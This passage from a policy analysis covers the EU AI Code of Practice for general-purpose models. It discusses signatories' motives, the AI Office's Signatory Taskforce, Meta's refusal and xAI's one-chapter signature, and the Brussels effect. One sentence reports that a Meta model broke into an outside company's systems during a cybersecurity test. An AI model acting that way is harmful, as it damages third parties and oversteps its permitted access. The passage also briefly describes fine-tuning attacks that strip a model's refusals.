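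The motives of the other five are less clear. The Commission's list of signatories includes Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER but doesn't give their reasons for signing. It is reasonable to guess that Microsoft and Amazon had similar reasons to Google's. Customers may have mattered more to companies that mainly sell to businesses, since a European bank or manufacturer that buys an AI product has its own legal duties and will want a supplier whose documentation is in order.

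### Why signing made sense

The strongest argument for signing is that the Act binds a company either way, and a company that does not sign has to devise and defend its own compliance method. The European Commission offered signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". Because the statute is so vague, a list of measures that the regulator has already found acceptable is very useful to a company's lawyers.

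The Commission also gave signatories some leeway at the start. Its FAQ cites the code's cybersecurity measures as an example of what could take time to put in place.

Signing offered only limited certainty. The Commission could change its enforcement policy, and the AI Office could find a signatory's criteria for acceptable risk too loose even if the company had followed the code's procedure. But a company that refused to sign would face the same uncertainty with less agreed guidance to rely on.

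American developers accept European law because the European market is large. OpenAI, for example, counted EU countries among its top markets worldwide for subscribers, developers and business customers. But a company can sell there without signing the code, so the size of the market explains the signatures only indirectly, by giving firms a reason to avoid friction with the regulator and reassure customers. OpenAI suggested something like this when it described signing as part of its commitment to "continuity, reliability, and trust" as the new rules took effect.

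The cost of signing also depended on how much the companies would have to change. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued that the code resembled what they already did, and for the safety chapter this is broadly right. They had safety frameworks, tested models for dangerous capabilities, and published documents about the results. But the code has stricter reporting rules. A company can choose the form of its system card and change it for the next model, while the code requires it to send the AI Office a report with specified contents and to report some kinds of incident within days. Neither company claimed that it already did what the copyright chapter requires. For a developer that trains on large amounts of web data, complying with that chapter may well have cost more than complying with the safety chapter.

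Common rules also appeal to a company that already pays for safety work because they make its competitors pay for it too. Anthropic came closest to this argument when it wrote that the industry needed transparency rules that hold companies accountable. It didn't present this as a commercial advantage and may well have been sincere, but the incentive exists either way. The incentive is limited because competitors are already bound by the Act and can choose not to sign the code.

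Lastly, signing was easy to undo, which suited Google because it had doubts. Walker wrote that Google was signing in the hope that the code "as applied" would give Europeans prompt access to good AI tools. If the AI Office applied it badly, Google could withdraw without a penalty, though it would lose some goodwill.

OpenAI, at least, was still using the code a year later. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code.

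### The Signatory Taskforce

All three companies had said in 2025 that they wanted to work with the AI Office on how it would apply the code. In early February 2026 the Office gave signatories a regular forum for this, the Signatory Taskforce. It came half a year after the first signatures, too late to be a reason for signing, so it is better seen as a reason for the companies to remain signatories.

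*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026) describes how the Taskforce works. The AI Office chairs it. Signatories may choose to join, and most have. It meets at least once a year, and the Office can call further meetings on its own or at members' request. Members discuss how to carry out the code's commitments, along with new research and technical developments, and hear what the regulator expects of them. They may comment on draft guidance, but their comments do not replace the Office's public consultations. The Commission modelled the Taskforce on a similar group for its code on disinformation.

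Taskforce membership is useful to companies because the code is loosely worded. Somebody has to decide what counts as a sufficient evaluation or an acceptable level of risk, and members can argue for their own interpretations and learn early which ones the AI Office will reject. The Taskforce cannot amend the code or excuse a company from the Act.

The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, took place about two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, one subject was "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which let a company change its approach to safety because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that one more model with a dangerous capability adds little danger if that capability is already available elsewhere.

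That reasoning has some merit, but it could defeat much of the purpose of a safety framework. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit on risk, but a broad marginal-risk clause could let the least careful company set it for everyone. The AI Office told the members that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This still permits the clauses, and how much it restricts them depends largely on what the Office would accept as exceptional. If several developers are releasing risky models at once, each could argue that its circumstances qualify.

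The Office also explained how information about a model's use after release could supplement the tests a company runs beforehand. Such information would help with risks that testers didn't anticipate, although it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

The rest of the meeting was about copyright. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* identifies the relevant part of the code as Measure 1.3, which requires signatories to make available to rights holders which web crawlers they use for training and how those crawlers treat robots.txt. Signatories must also publish the other steps they take to respect a rights holder's refusal, and offer a way to be notified automatically when any of this changes. Publishers need this information to know which crawlers to block.

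The AI Office publishes a list of the Taskforce's members and high-level summaries of its meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. The accounts of the July meeting cover what the Office told the companies, including its position on marginal-risk clauses, but not what any company said in reply or whose framework prompted the discussion of those clauses. Publishers and safety groups are not members, although the Taskforce may ask third parties for their views.

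### How the list has changed

The Commission updates its public list as companies join or leave, and saved copies let readers compare versions. The table leaves out xAI, which is listed in every version as having signed only one chapter.

| Date of the copy | Signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and re-inventa are new; Re-AuditIA is gone |
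| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta is new; eight names are gone |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

The eight names missing from the European Commission's list by 1 August 2026 are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None of them is a major model developer. All eight American companies were still on the list then and in September.

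The removals probably happened between early February and the end of July 2026. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories on 3 February, which matches the 28 names plus xAI. The April copy does not mention the Taskforce, so it may be an older version of the page and cannot reliably narrow that range.

The Commission gives no reason for the removals, either on the list or in its FAQ. Some of these organisations may have been removed because they never had a general-purpose model. The Commission had invited "potential future" providers to sign, so a small firm could join early, perhaps for the publicity. But the Commission had also promised to monitor whether signatories keep to the code, which it can't do at a company without a model. With enforcement due on 2 August 2026, it had a reason to remove such firms, and they had a reason to take their own names off.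 Other firms may have closed, changed their names or decided that the code was too much work. The list alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

The total is a poor measure of the code's reach. Whatever the reason for the fall from 28 signatories to 21, the list lost none of the developers whose models are most likely to carry systemic risk. It matters more that Meta has never been on the list, and neither have the Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

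The eight American companies remained signatories through the tariff threats of August 2025 and the visa bans that December, even as enforcement approached. This is some evidence that they still found signing worthwhile, or at least not burdensome enough to withdraw. It is not strong evidence of enthusiasm, because a company that withdrew just before the Commission gained the power to fine it would have drawn the attention it had signed to avoid.

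## Meta's refusal and xAI's signature of one chapter

In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the draft of the code then in circulation. On 18 July, eight days after the final text came out, he posted on LinkedIn that Meta had reviewed it carefully and would not sign it, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Two weeks later xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter but did not commit to the other two. xAI thus accepted ten of the code's twelve commitments, while Meta accepted none.

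### Kaplan's objections

In a short July post, Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers, and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that the code would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He didn't say which measures he meant, so anyone checking his claims has to infer from the code which ones he probably had in mind.

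His concern about legal uncertainty was reasonable. In July 2025 nobody knew how strictly the AI Office would interpret the code's vaguer terms, and a company would find out only after signing. Signing creates no presumption of conformity, so a company could follow the whole code and still have to argue that it complied with the Act. Rights holders suing a developer might also quote its written promises in court. That may have mattered to Meta, because authors were already suing it in California for training its models on pirated books.

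But a company that refuses to sign still faces the Act, which is vaguer than the code. The Commission also reduced some of the uncertainty on the day of Kaplan's post by publishing the guidance that Kroet mentions. Under this guidance, someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes a provider in their own right only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This was particularly relevant to Meta because other people had made thousands of altered versions of its models.

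Kaplan's warning about European access to models had a precedent. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly about privacy law, though, and Meta itself chose to withhold the model. The episode makes Kaplan's threat credible, but it doesn't show that the code would have forced Meta to carry it out.

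Kaplan wrote that Meta shared the concerns of more than 40 of Europe's largest companies, which had signed a letter earlier that month asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the AI Act. ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* names Airbus, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies among the companies that wanted a two-year delay. It also names Google and Meta, but Meta probably had not signed the letter, since Kaplan described it as the work of European businesses.

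The letter is decent evidence that American technology companies were not alone in worrying about the Act. Most of its signatories buy AI models or build products on them, and they would suffer if developers kept their best models out of Europe. But they were asking for more time before the law applied, which is a separate issue from whether the code goes beyond the law. A company could want the delay and still sign the code, as Mistral did.

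### What the code means for open models

Kaplan's argument is strongest for a company that gives its models away. In July 2025 Meta's main models were the Llama family, which it released with open weights, so anyone could download them, alter them and run them on their own machines.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but Meta couldn't expect much help from this. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, almost four times the threshold. The licence must also be open. According to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that rules out non-commercial clauses and user thresholds. Llama's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, so even Meta's smaller models may have missed the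 exemption.

Three parts of the code would have been especially awkward for Meta:

- **Safeguards that survive tampering.** A signatory's safety measures must be robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. In such an attack, somebody retrains a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can block the retraining or cut off the user. Once the weights are public, it can do neither.
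- **Monitoring after release.** Signatories watch how people use their models and look for risks that testing missed. Meta can do this inside its own apps, but it has no view of a copy of Llama running on somebody else's computer.
- **Copyright in outputs.** Signatories take technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected works. A closed developer can add a filter between the model and the user. An open developer has to build the safeguard into the model itself, where it is harder to do well and easier for others to remove.

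The drafters made some allowances for open models. A signatory no longer has to protect a model's weights from theft once it has published them, and a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from the security commitment. On copyright, an open-source developer can warn users against infringement in the model's documentation, whereas other companies would prohibit it in their terms of use.

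Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks whatever licence they use, so a company whose safeguards disappear after release has a legal problem whether or not it signs the code. By refusing to sign, Meta remained free to make a different argument to the AI Office, for instance that an open release adds little risk when similar models are already available, or that outside researchers find and fix flaws in open models faster. Those arguments are reasonable, but Meta would have to convince the regulator of them without an agreed method to rely on.

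### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Three measures are good tests of Kaplan's claim. The one that most clearly goes beyond the Act is the commitment to bring in outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. Even with the exceptions in the final text, Kaplan was right that this commits signatories to something the Act does not clearly require.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report about each model with systemic risk. Under Article 53, a provider prepares technical documentation and hands it over on request. Under the code, it sends the report without waiting for a request, normally by the time it releases the model, so the AI Office can start asking questions as soon as the model comes out. Much of the content is the same, since the Act already requires the documentation to describe how the company evaluated the model and what it found. The report therefore adds modestly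 to a company's obligations, and even less to Meta's, because the Commission expects companies that don't sign to report their measures anyway.

The copyright chapter is the most debatable. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular with rights holders' refusals to allow data mining. A promise not to get around paywalls fits fairly well within that requirement. The promise about outputs fits less clearly, because if a user gets a model to reproduce a song lyric, it is not obvious whether the developer, the user or the company running the service has infringed. European courts had barely begun to address the question in July 2025, so a signatory promises to prevent something for which it might not have been liable.

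So the code adds to the Act in places, but "far beyond the scope" is an overstatement. All three measures deal with subjects that Articles 53 and 55 already cover, and none binds a company that hasn't signed.

That last point is also the drafters' main answer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, hosts a copy of the code with a statement from the experts who led the work on the safety chapter. They call the code a voluntary tool and describe their chapter as "a way of complying" with part of the Act, which leaves room for others. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, answered such complaints more broadly when the code came out, saying that stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP. Her claim was odd, since one company had called an earlier draft unworkable.

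Neither answer goes through the measures one by one. The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate two weeks after Kaplan's post, but they were assessing whether it covered the Act's duties well enough. An assessment like that will show whether a code requires too little of companies, but is much less likely to show whether it requires too much.

### xAI and the safety chapter

xAI announced its decision in a post on X on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes it. The company wrote that it supports AI safety and would sign that chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions clear overreach. Reuters asked whether xAI planned to sign the other two chapters and got no reply before publishing.

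Google had announced its decision the day before, and Stieffatre reports both companies' decisions in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Both disliked the copyright provisions, but Google signed all three chapters, so that objection alone doesn't explain xAI's decision. xAI may have disliked the provisions more than Google did, or cared less about its relations with Brussels, where its sister business, the social network X, was already under investigation.

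xAI's support for the safety chapter may well have been sincere. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and in 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that most of the industry opposed and the governor vetoed. A less flattering explanation is also possible. The safety chapter lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the copyright chapter contains fairly specific promises about what its crawlers may collect. A company that wanted to keep its options open could reasonably find the longer chapter easier to accept.

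The Act has separate provisions on relying on a code for the Article 53 duties and for the Article 55 duties, and xAI's signature covers only the latter. xAI can cite the code when the AI Office asks how it evaluates its models, reduces systemic risks, reports incidents and protects its weights. Like Meta, it can't cite the code for its technical documentation, the information it gives to companies that build on its models, or its copyright policy.

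xAI also gains less from not signing the copyright chapter than its post might suggest. The Act still requires it to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training content. xAI keeps some choice over its methods but has to defend them.

Musk has since merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, but the signature most likely binds xAI alone. The European Commission's list of signatories still named xAI in September 2026 and did not mention SpaceX. A company's commitments do not normally lapse when somebody buys it, and xAI seems to have survived as a separate legal entity, since it was still pursuing a court case under its own name that summer. If SpaceX offered the Grok models in Europe under its own name, it would probably become their provider and have to decide for itself whether to sign.

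### The California lawsuit

That court case concerns a California law, AB 2013, that imposes a duty much like one of the European ones. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. xAI sued the state a few days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), xAI's main arguments were that the law violates the company's right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets.

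In January xAI asked the court to block the law while the case went on. It claimed in its motion that disclosure would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argued that the law was too vague and took valuable information without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal turned the request down in March. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but he found the claim about uncompensated taking too abstract, according to the trade publication PPC Land. To win on that claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose qualified as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about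 the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but a court needs more than a possibility before it suspends a law.

xAI appealed. By July 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief in favour of disclosure, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

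The lawsuit only partly matches xAI's objection to the European code. In 2025 xAI complained about copyright, and the relevant chapter mostly concerns how a company collects material and what its models reproduce, whereas the California lawsuit is about disclosure. In both cases, xAI doesn't want governments to set terms for its training data. If it thinks California's summary reveals trade secrets, it presumably thinks the same of the European one, which must list the main web domains a company has scraped. But the European summary is compulsory for every provider, so xAI could not avoid it by refusing a chapter of the code. Its arguments from the US Constitution don't apply in Europe, where it would have to rely on the Act's own provisions on trade secrets, under which the summary should be broad in scope without going into technical detail.

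### Did Washington's hostility cause the refusals?

The Trump administration opposed the code, Meta refused it and xAI rejected most of its chapters, but the timing doesn't support a simple connection between these facts. Kaplan turned down the draft two months before the US Mission sent its letter. Meta had also complained about European AI rules while Joe Biden was still president. According to ITPro's report on the refusal, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then the head of Spotify, published a joint statement in the summer of 2024 against Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation".

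There is better evidence that Meta influenced Washington than that Washington influenced Meta. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* lists cases in which the administration took up Meta's complaints about foreign governments. In May 2025, for example, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who limit Americans' speech online, after Zuckerberg had accused the EU of censorship. These cases concern online platforms rather than AI, and similar views do not prove that Meta was behind the policy. But they suggest that Meta did not need Washington's prompting to object to EU regulation.

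The eight American companies that signed the full code are also a problem for the theory. They faced the same administration and the same threats of tariffs on Europe, and several had more federal business to lose than Meta did. They all knew Washington's opinion of the code, so that opinion can't explain why Meta refused and they signed.

The theory is even weaker for xAI. Musk had left his post in the administration at the end of May 2025 and fallen out with Trump publicly in June. A company that wanted to please the White House that July would probably not have signed the safety chapter, which contained several of the measures the US Mission disliked. The administration has since helped xAI, but in a different dispute. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

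Washington may still have made refusal less risky for Meta. Kaplan said in February 2025 that the administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and a company that expects such help has less reason to fear annoying a regulator. This seems a plausible explanation for Meta's confidence, but it doesn't explain Meta's objections well, because they were older.

A simpler explanation is that Meta had fewer customers to reassure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were selling AI to European companies and governments, which prefer suppliers on good terms with the regulator. In 2025 Meta made nearly all its money from advertising and gave its models away. It also had until August 2027 to bring its existing models into compliance, so refusing to sign had few consequences for it at first.

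### Meta and the federal reviews

In 2026 Meta also held out against the US government's efforts to evaluate AI models. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release. NIST announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government in this way. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their most capable models for review.

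Three weeks later the New York Times reported that officials had been pressing Meta by email to take part. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. According to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, a Meta spokesperson said the company shared the government's aims, was working through the details and hoped to sign an agreement soon.

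The standoff seems to have ended within six weeks. Meta was among the companies that met officials at the White House on 4 August, and Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to a voluntary framework for government review. It is unclear whether Meta also signed a testing agreement with CAISI, as its rivals did. The government has kept the framework secret, but Nolan's sources believe it excludes open-weight models. If so, Meta gave up little, because it could avoid a review by publishing a model's weights.

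By September Zuckerberg was helping to shape federal policy. On the 29th he and Musk were among the executives who signed a voluntary accord with Trump, in which the companies promised internal controls and an independent external auditor to check them (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The idea for the accord came out of a conversation that involved Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

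Meta accepted outside scrutiny from Washington fourteen months after it had refused a European code that included some, though auditing a company's controls is different from testing its models. Because nobody can fine Meta for breaking the accord, its acceptance suggests that it objects less to scrutiny itself than to scrutiny by a regulator that can punish it. Its delay over the federal reviews shows that it wasn't simply following the administration's lead.

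The two companies' earlier promises are a poor guide to what they did in Europe. Meta was one of the seven companies that made safety commitments to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), and it made the Seoul commitments the following year. xAI made only the Seoul ones. Scale AI also joined the White House commitments, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, now runs Meta's AI work. If companies had signed the European code because they had already promised much the same at home, Meta should have been more likely than xAI to accept the safety chapter.

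### Complying by other means

A company that doesn't sign the code must explain to the AI Office how it complies with the law, but not to the public. Its technical documentation, the report on its measures and any comparison with the code can stay confidential. The main exception is the summary of training content, which it must publish. Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have published a comparison with the parts of the code it rejected, but outsiders can't infer from this that either is breaking the law.

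Meta and xAI have both published safety frameworks, as they promised in Seoul. Meta's came out in February 2025, before the code was finished. It concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and left out loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that signatories must examine for every model. A comparison with the code would have to explain that gap or show how Meta has since filled it. xAI published its risk management framework in August 2025, three weeks after announcing its signature. The framework falls under the chapter xAI signed, so it does not demonstrate compliance on transparency or copyright.

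There is also some public evidence of testing at Meta. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta's researchers ran Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, through a set of high-stakes scenarios called PropensityBench before the model's release in April 2026. The university developed PropensityBench with Scale AI. Meta has paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale, so the test was not entirely independent of the company. The test could still support Meta's case under Article 55, but it covers only one of that article's duties.

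The refusal could also matter for incident reporting. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 a later version, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a contractor mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Whether this was a "serious incident" under the Act is debatable. If it was, and the model was on the European market, Meta had to report it "without undue delay", while a signatory would have had a fixed number of days.

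The Muse models have changed Meta's position in Europe more than any document it has published. Unlike Llama, they came out after August 2025, so each one has to comply with the AI Act from the day Meta offers it in the EU. Meta has also become much less open. It kept the first Muse Spark closed and at launch gave only selected partners access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model. Fortune (2026) judged that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

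In August 2026 Meta partly reversed course and released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. In an essay published with the models, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026). But it had made no such decision about Muse Spark 1.3 when it released that model in September, or about its most capable model, Muse Wonder, in October.

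If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, Meta owes full documentation under the AI Act whether or not it publishes the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model took more than 10^25 operations to train. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model that strong almost certainly passed that threshold. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) states that the choice of whether to publish the weights decides what Meta owes, which would be true of a smaller model.

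Meta's best argument was that the code suits open developers badly, but this now applies to much less of what Meta does. The company could filter Muse Wonder's outputs, watch for misuse and cut off users, just as OpenAI can. It has also begun selling developers access to the model, which gives it more customers who might ask about European compliance. Meta still hasn't signed, so openness was probably never its only reason for refusing.

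In September 2026, Meta was still absent from the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI was still listed for only one chapter. The Commission had gained the power to fine them a month earlier. Neither company appears to have changed its position since. Each can still sign the full code at any time.

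## Does European law hold firms to pledges Washington dropped? The two answers

Five of the seven companies that made the first safety pledges to the Biden White House in 2023 later signed the whole European code. Optimists conclude that a binding foreign law has replaced the American promises, and that a change of government in Washington can't undo it. Sceptics think the companies agreed to what they were already doing, and that the EU is poorly equipped to make them do more. Few people hold either view without qualification, and some of the sceptics' best arguments come from supporters of the code.

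### The optimists' case

The case starts with the pledges' weakness. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies also presented the pledges as temporary. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued that September, describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The companies probably expected Congress to write the rules that would replace the pledges, but a foreign law could also replace them.

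The mechanism that optimists have in mind works like this:

1. An American company promises its own government that it will test its models and guard them against theft.
2. A new administration loses interest, and nobody in Washington asks whether the company is keeping its promise.
3. The AI Act imposes similar duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and an American president can't repeal it.
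4. The company wants European customers, so it does the work the Act requires and signs the code to show how.
5. It sells the same model at home, so Americans also get a model that has been through the European process.

The last step in the argument is the Brussels effect, the tendency of firms to follow EU rules outside the EU because its market is so large. Without this effect, European law could still bind American companies, but only Europe would benefit. The argument also works only where the Act and the pledges overlap, because the Commission can enforce the Act but can't punish a company for breaking a promise to the White House.

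Two days after the code came out, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, argued much of this case in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thought the code would push companies to do more than they already did. At the time, no company's safety framework dealt thoroughly with all four of the code's named risks. Anthropic's, for instance, covered cyberattacks incompletely and didn't cover manipulation. Companies also tended to compare a model's test scores with a threshold for dangerous capabilities, whereas the code requires them to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. He also thought global companies might find it easier to apply the code everywhere than to run a separate process for Europe.

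Papadatos overstated the incentive to sign because he wrongly believed that following the code brings a presumption of conformity. His comparison with existing practice doesn't depend on that mistake.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called their own work the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote more cautiously that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of frontier developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommends that the AI Office share what it learned from the drafting with the international network of AI safety institutes and with the OECD, which would spread the code's influence through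 governments instead of markets.

### Bradford's conditions, applied to AI models

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the idea in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*, which argued that the EU exports its rules without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. She distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper or simpler than several. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply with the EU's rules lobby for them.

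In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book on the subject, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions that must all hold for the de facto form to occur.

The Brussels Effect requires a consumer market so large that companies won't leave it. Europe qualifies, at least for developers with many paying customers there. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which builds on Bradford's work, argues that the absolute size of the European market determines whether a company stays, while its size relative to other markets affects whether the company offers the European version elsewhere. American developers have a very big market at home, so they have more reason to stay in Europe than to treat European rules as their global default. The study also finds the effect more likely in industries dominated by a few multinational firms,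 as AI is.

The regulator must also have the capacity to write good rules and enforce them, which was doubtful in July 2025. The experts who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development. However, they had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and even a fairly small office can get to know that many companies well.

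Bradford's next condition is the political will to set strict rules, which she thinks the EU has had and the United States has lacked. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is good evidence that the EU had that will then, but not that it is willing to apply the rules to American companies during a trade dispute. Siegmann and Anderljung also point out that a European rule can only have an effect abroad if it is stricter than the rules there on at least some points.

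The targets of regulation must be "inelastic", meaning that they can't move away to escape it. Investors can take their capital to another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are. The AI Act meets this condition fairly well, because a developer's duties depend on where it offers a model, not where it has its headquarters. A developer could still keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024. That costs the company little if it gives the model away, but a lot if European businesses are paying for it.

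The fifth condition, non-divisibility, is the most important one in the theory, by Bradford's own account. A company must find it impractical, or at least unattractive, to run one version of its business for Europe and another for everyone else. She gives several possible reasons. Sometimes the law leaves no choice, as when companies want to merge globally and can't do it country by country. Sometimes the technology is hard to separate, or separate versions would cost too much. Some firms also don't want customers elsewhere to think their interests matter less than Europeans' do.

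Developers can only partly separate a European version of an AI model from the one they sell elsewhere. Training is the hardest part to split, because a frontier model is very expensive to train and developers normally sell the same one worldwide. Using different training data for Europe would require a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and they think a global standard is more likely when a separate version would require it. So when a signatory's crawlers obey robots.txt, the resulting model is probably different for everyone. Protection of the weights is also hard to split, since a thief who steals them in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Testing before release is similar, because a finding that a model can help someone build a weapon applies wherever the model is sold.

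Other measures are easy to limit to Europe. A developer can launch later there, filter outputs only for European users, or send the AI Office a report that no American official reads. So if Bradford's theory is right, the code's effect outside Europe should be strongest on the work companies do before release, and weaker on what users see and what the public can read.

### A forecast from 2022 and what followed

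Siegmann and Anderljung published their study in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. They worked from the Commission's original proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably have a de facto effect, above all the rules for high-risk systems such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They were more guarded about "foundation models", then the usual term for what the Act now calls general-purpose models. They thought there might be a de facto effect on these if complying required fundamental changes to the models and the market for high-risk systems grew a lot. They also anticipated that legislators might add duties for such models, as legislators later did.

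The timetable has since made the forecast hard to check. The duties on models came first, and the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so the part of the Act that they considered most likely to spread is still untested. They also expected an effect on models partly because developers would want products built on their models to satisfy the high-risk rules, and the delay has weakened that reason for now.

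Their predictions about American law were more accurate. They thought it unlikely that the federal government would copy the Act, but plausible that some states would adopt similar rules, most notably California, which had already passed a privacy law like the GDPR. They also said companies might help by lobbying their own governments to adopt rules the companies already followed in Europe, though they knew of only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, that had been shown to spread this way.

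A month after the code came out, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to the governor, the company's head of global affairs argued that the code already had requirements similar to many that the state was considering.

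OpenAI asked California to accept the code as a substitute for state requirements, and a federal agreement would have served equally well. If California had agreed, a company could have met its state obligations without the state adopting any of the European ones. An optimist could still cite the request as a case of a European text entering American lawmaking through a company that had just agreed to follow it.

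Some newer evidence comes from outside the AI industry. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cite the Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based". The figure doesn't show what share of non-EU companies cite the Act, and a company can mention a law in its annual report without changing anything. The analysis is therefore better evidence of awareness of the Act than of how OpenAI or Google tests a model.

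The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had already made a global change to comply with EU rules, and that other providers might do the same where they found it tolerable. This is closer to what Bradford describes, but one change by one company doesn't establish a pattern, and many EU AI rules have nothing to do with the code.

The record looks poor for the de jure form, in which other governments copy EU law. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that few governments have copied the Act, because its complexity, timing and upfront costs put them off. But it acknowledges that a scandal could change this, and that a few large companies might decide it was cheaper to build to one standard.

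### The sceptics' case

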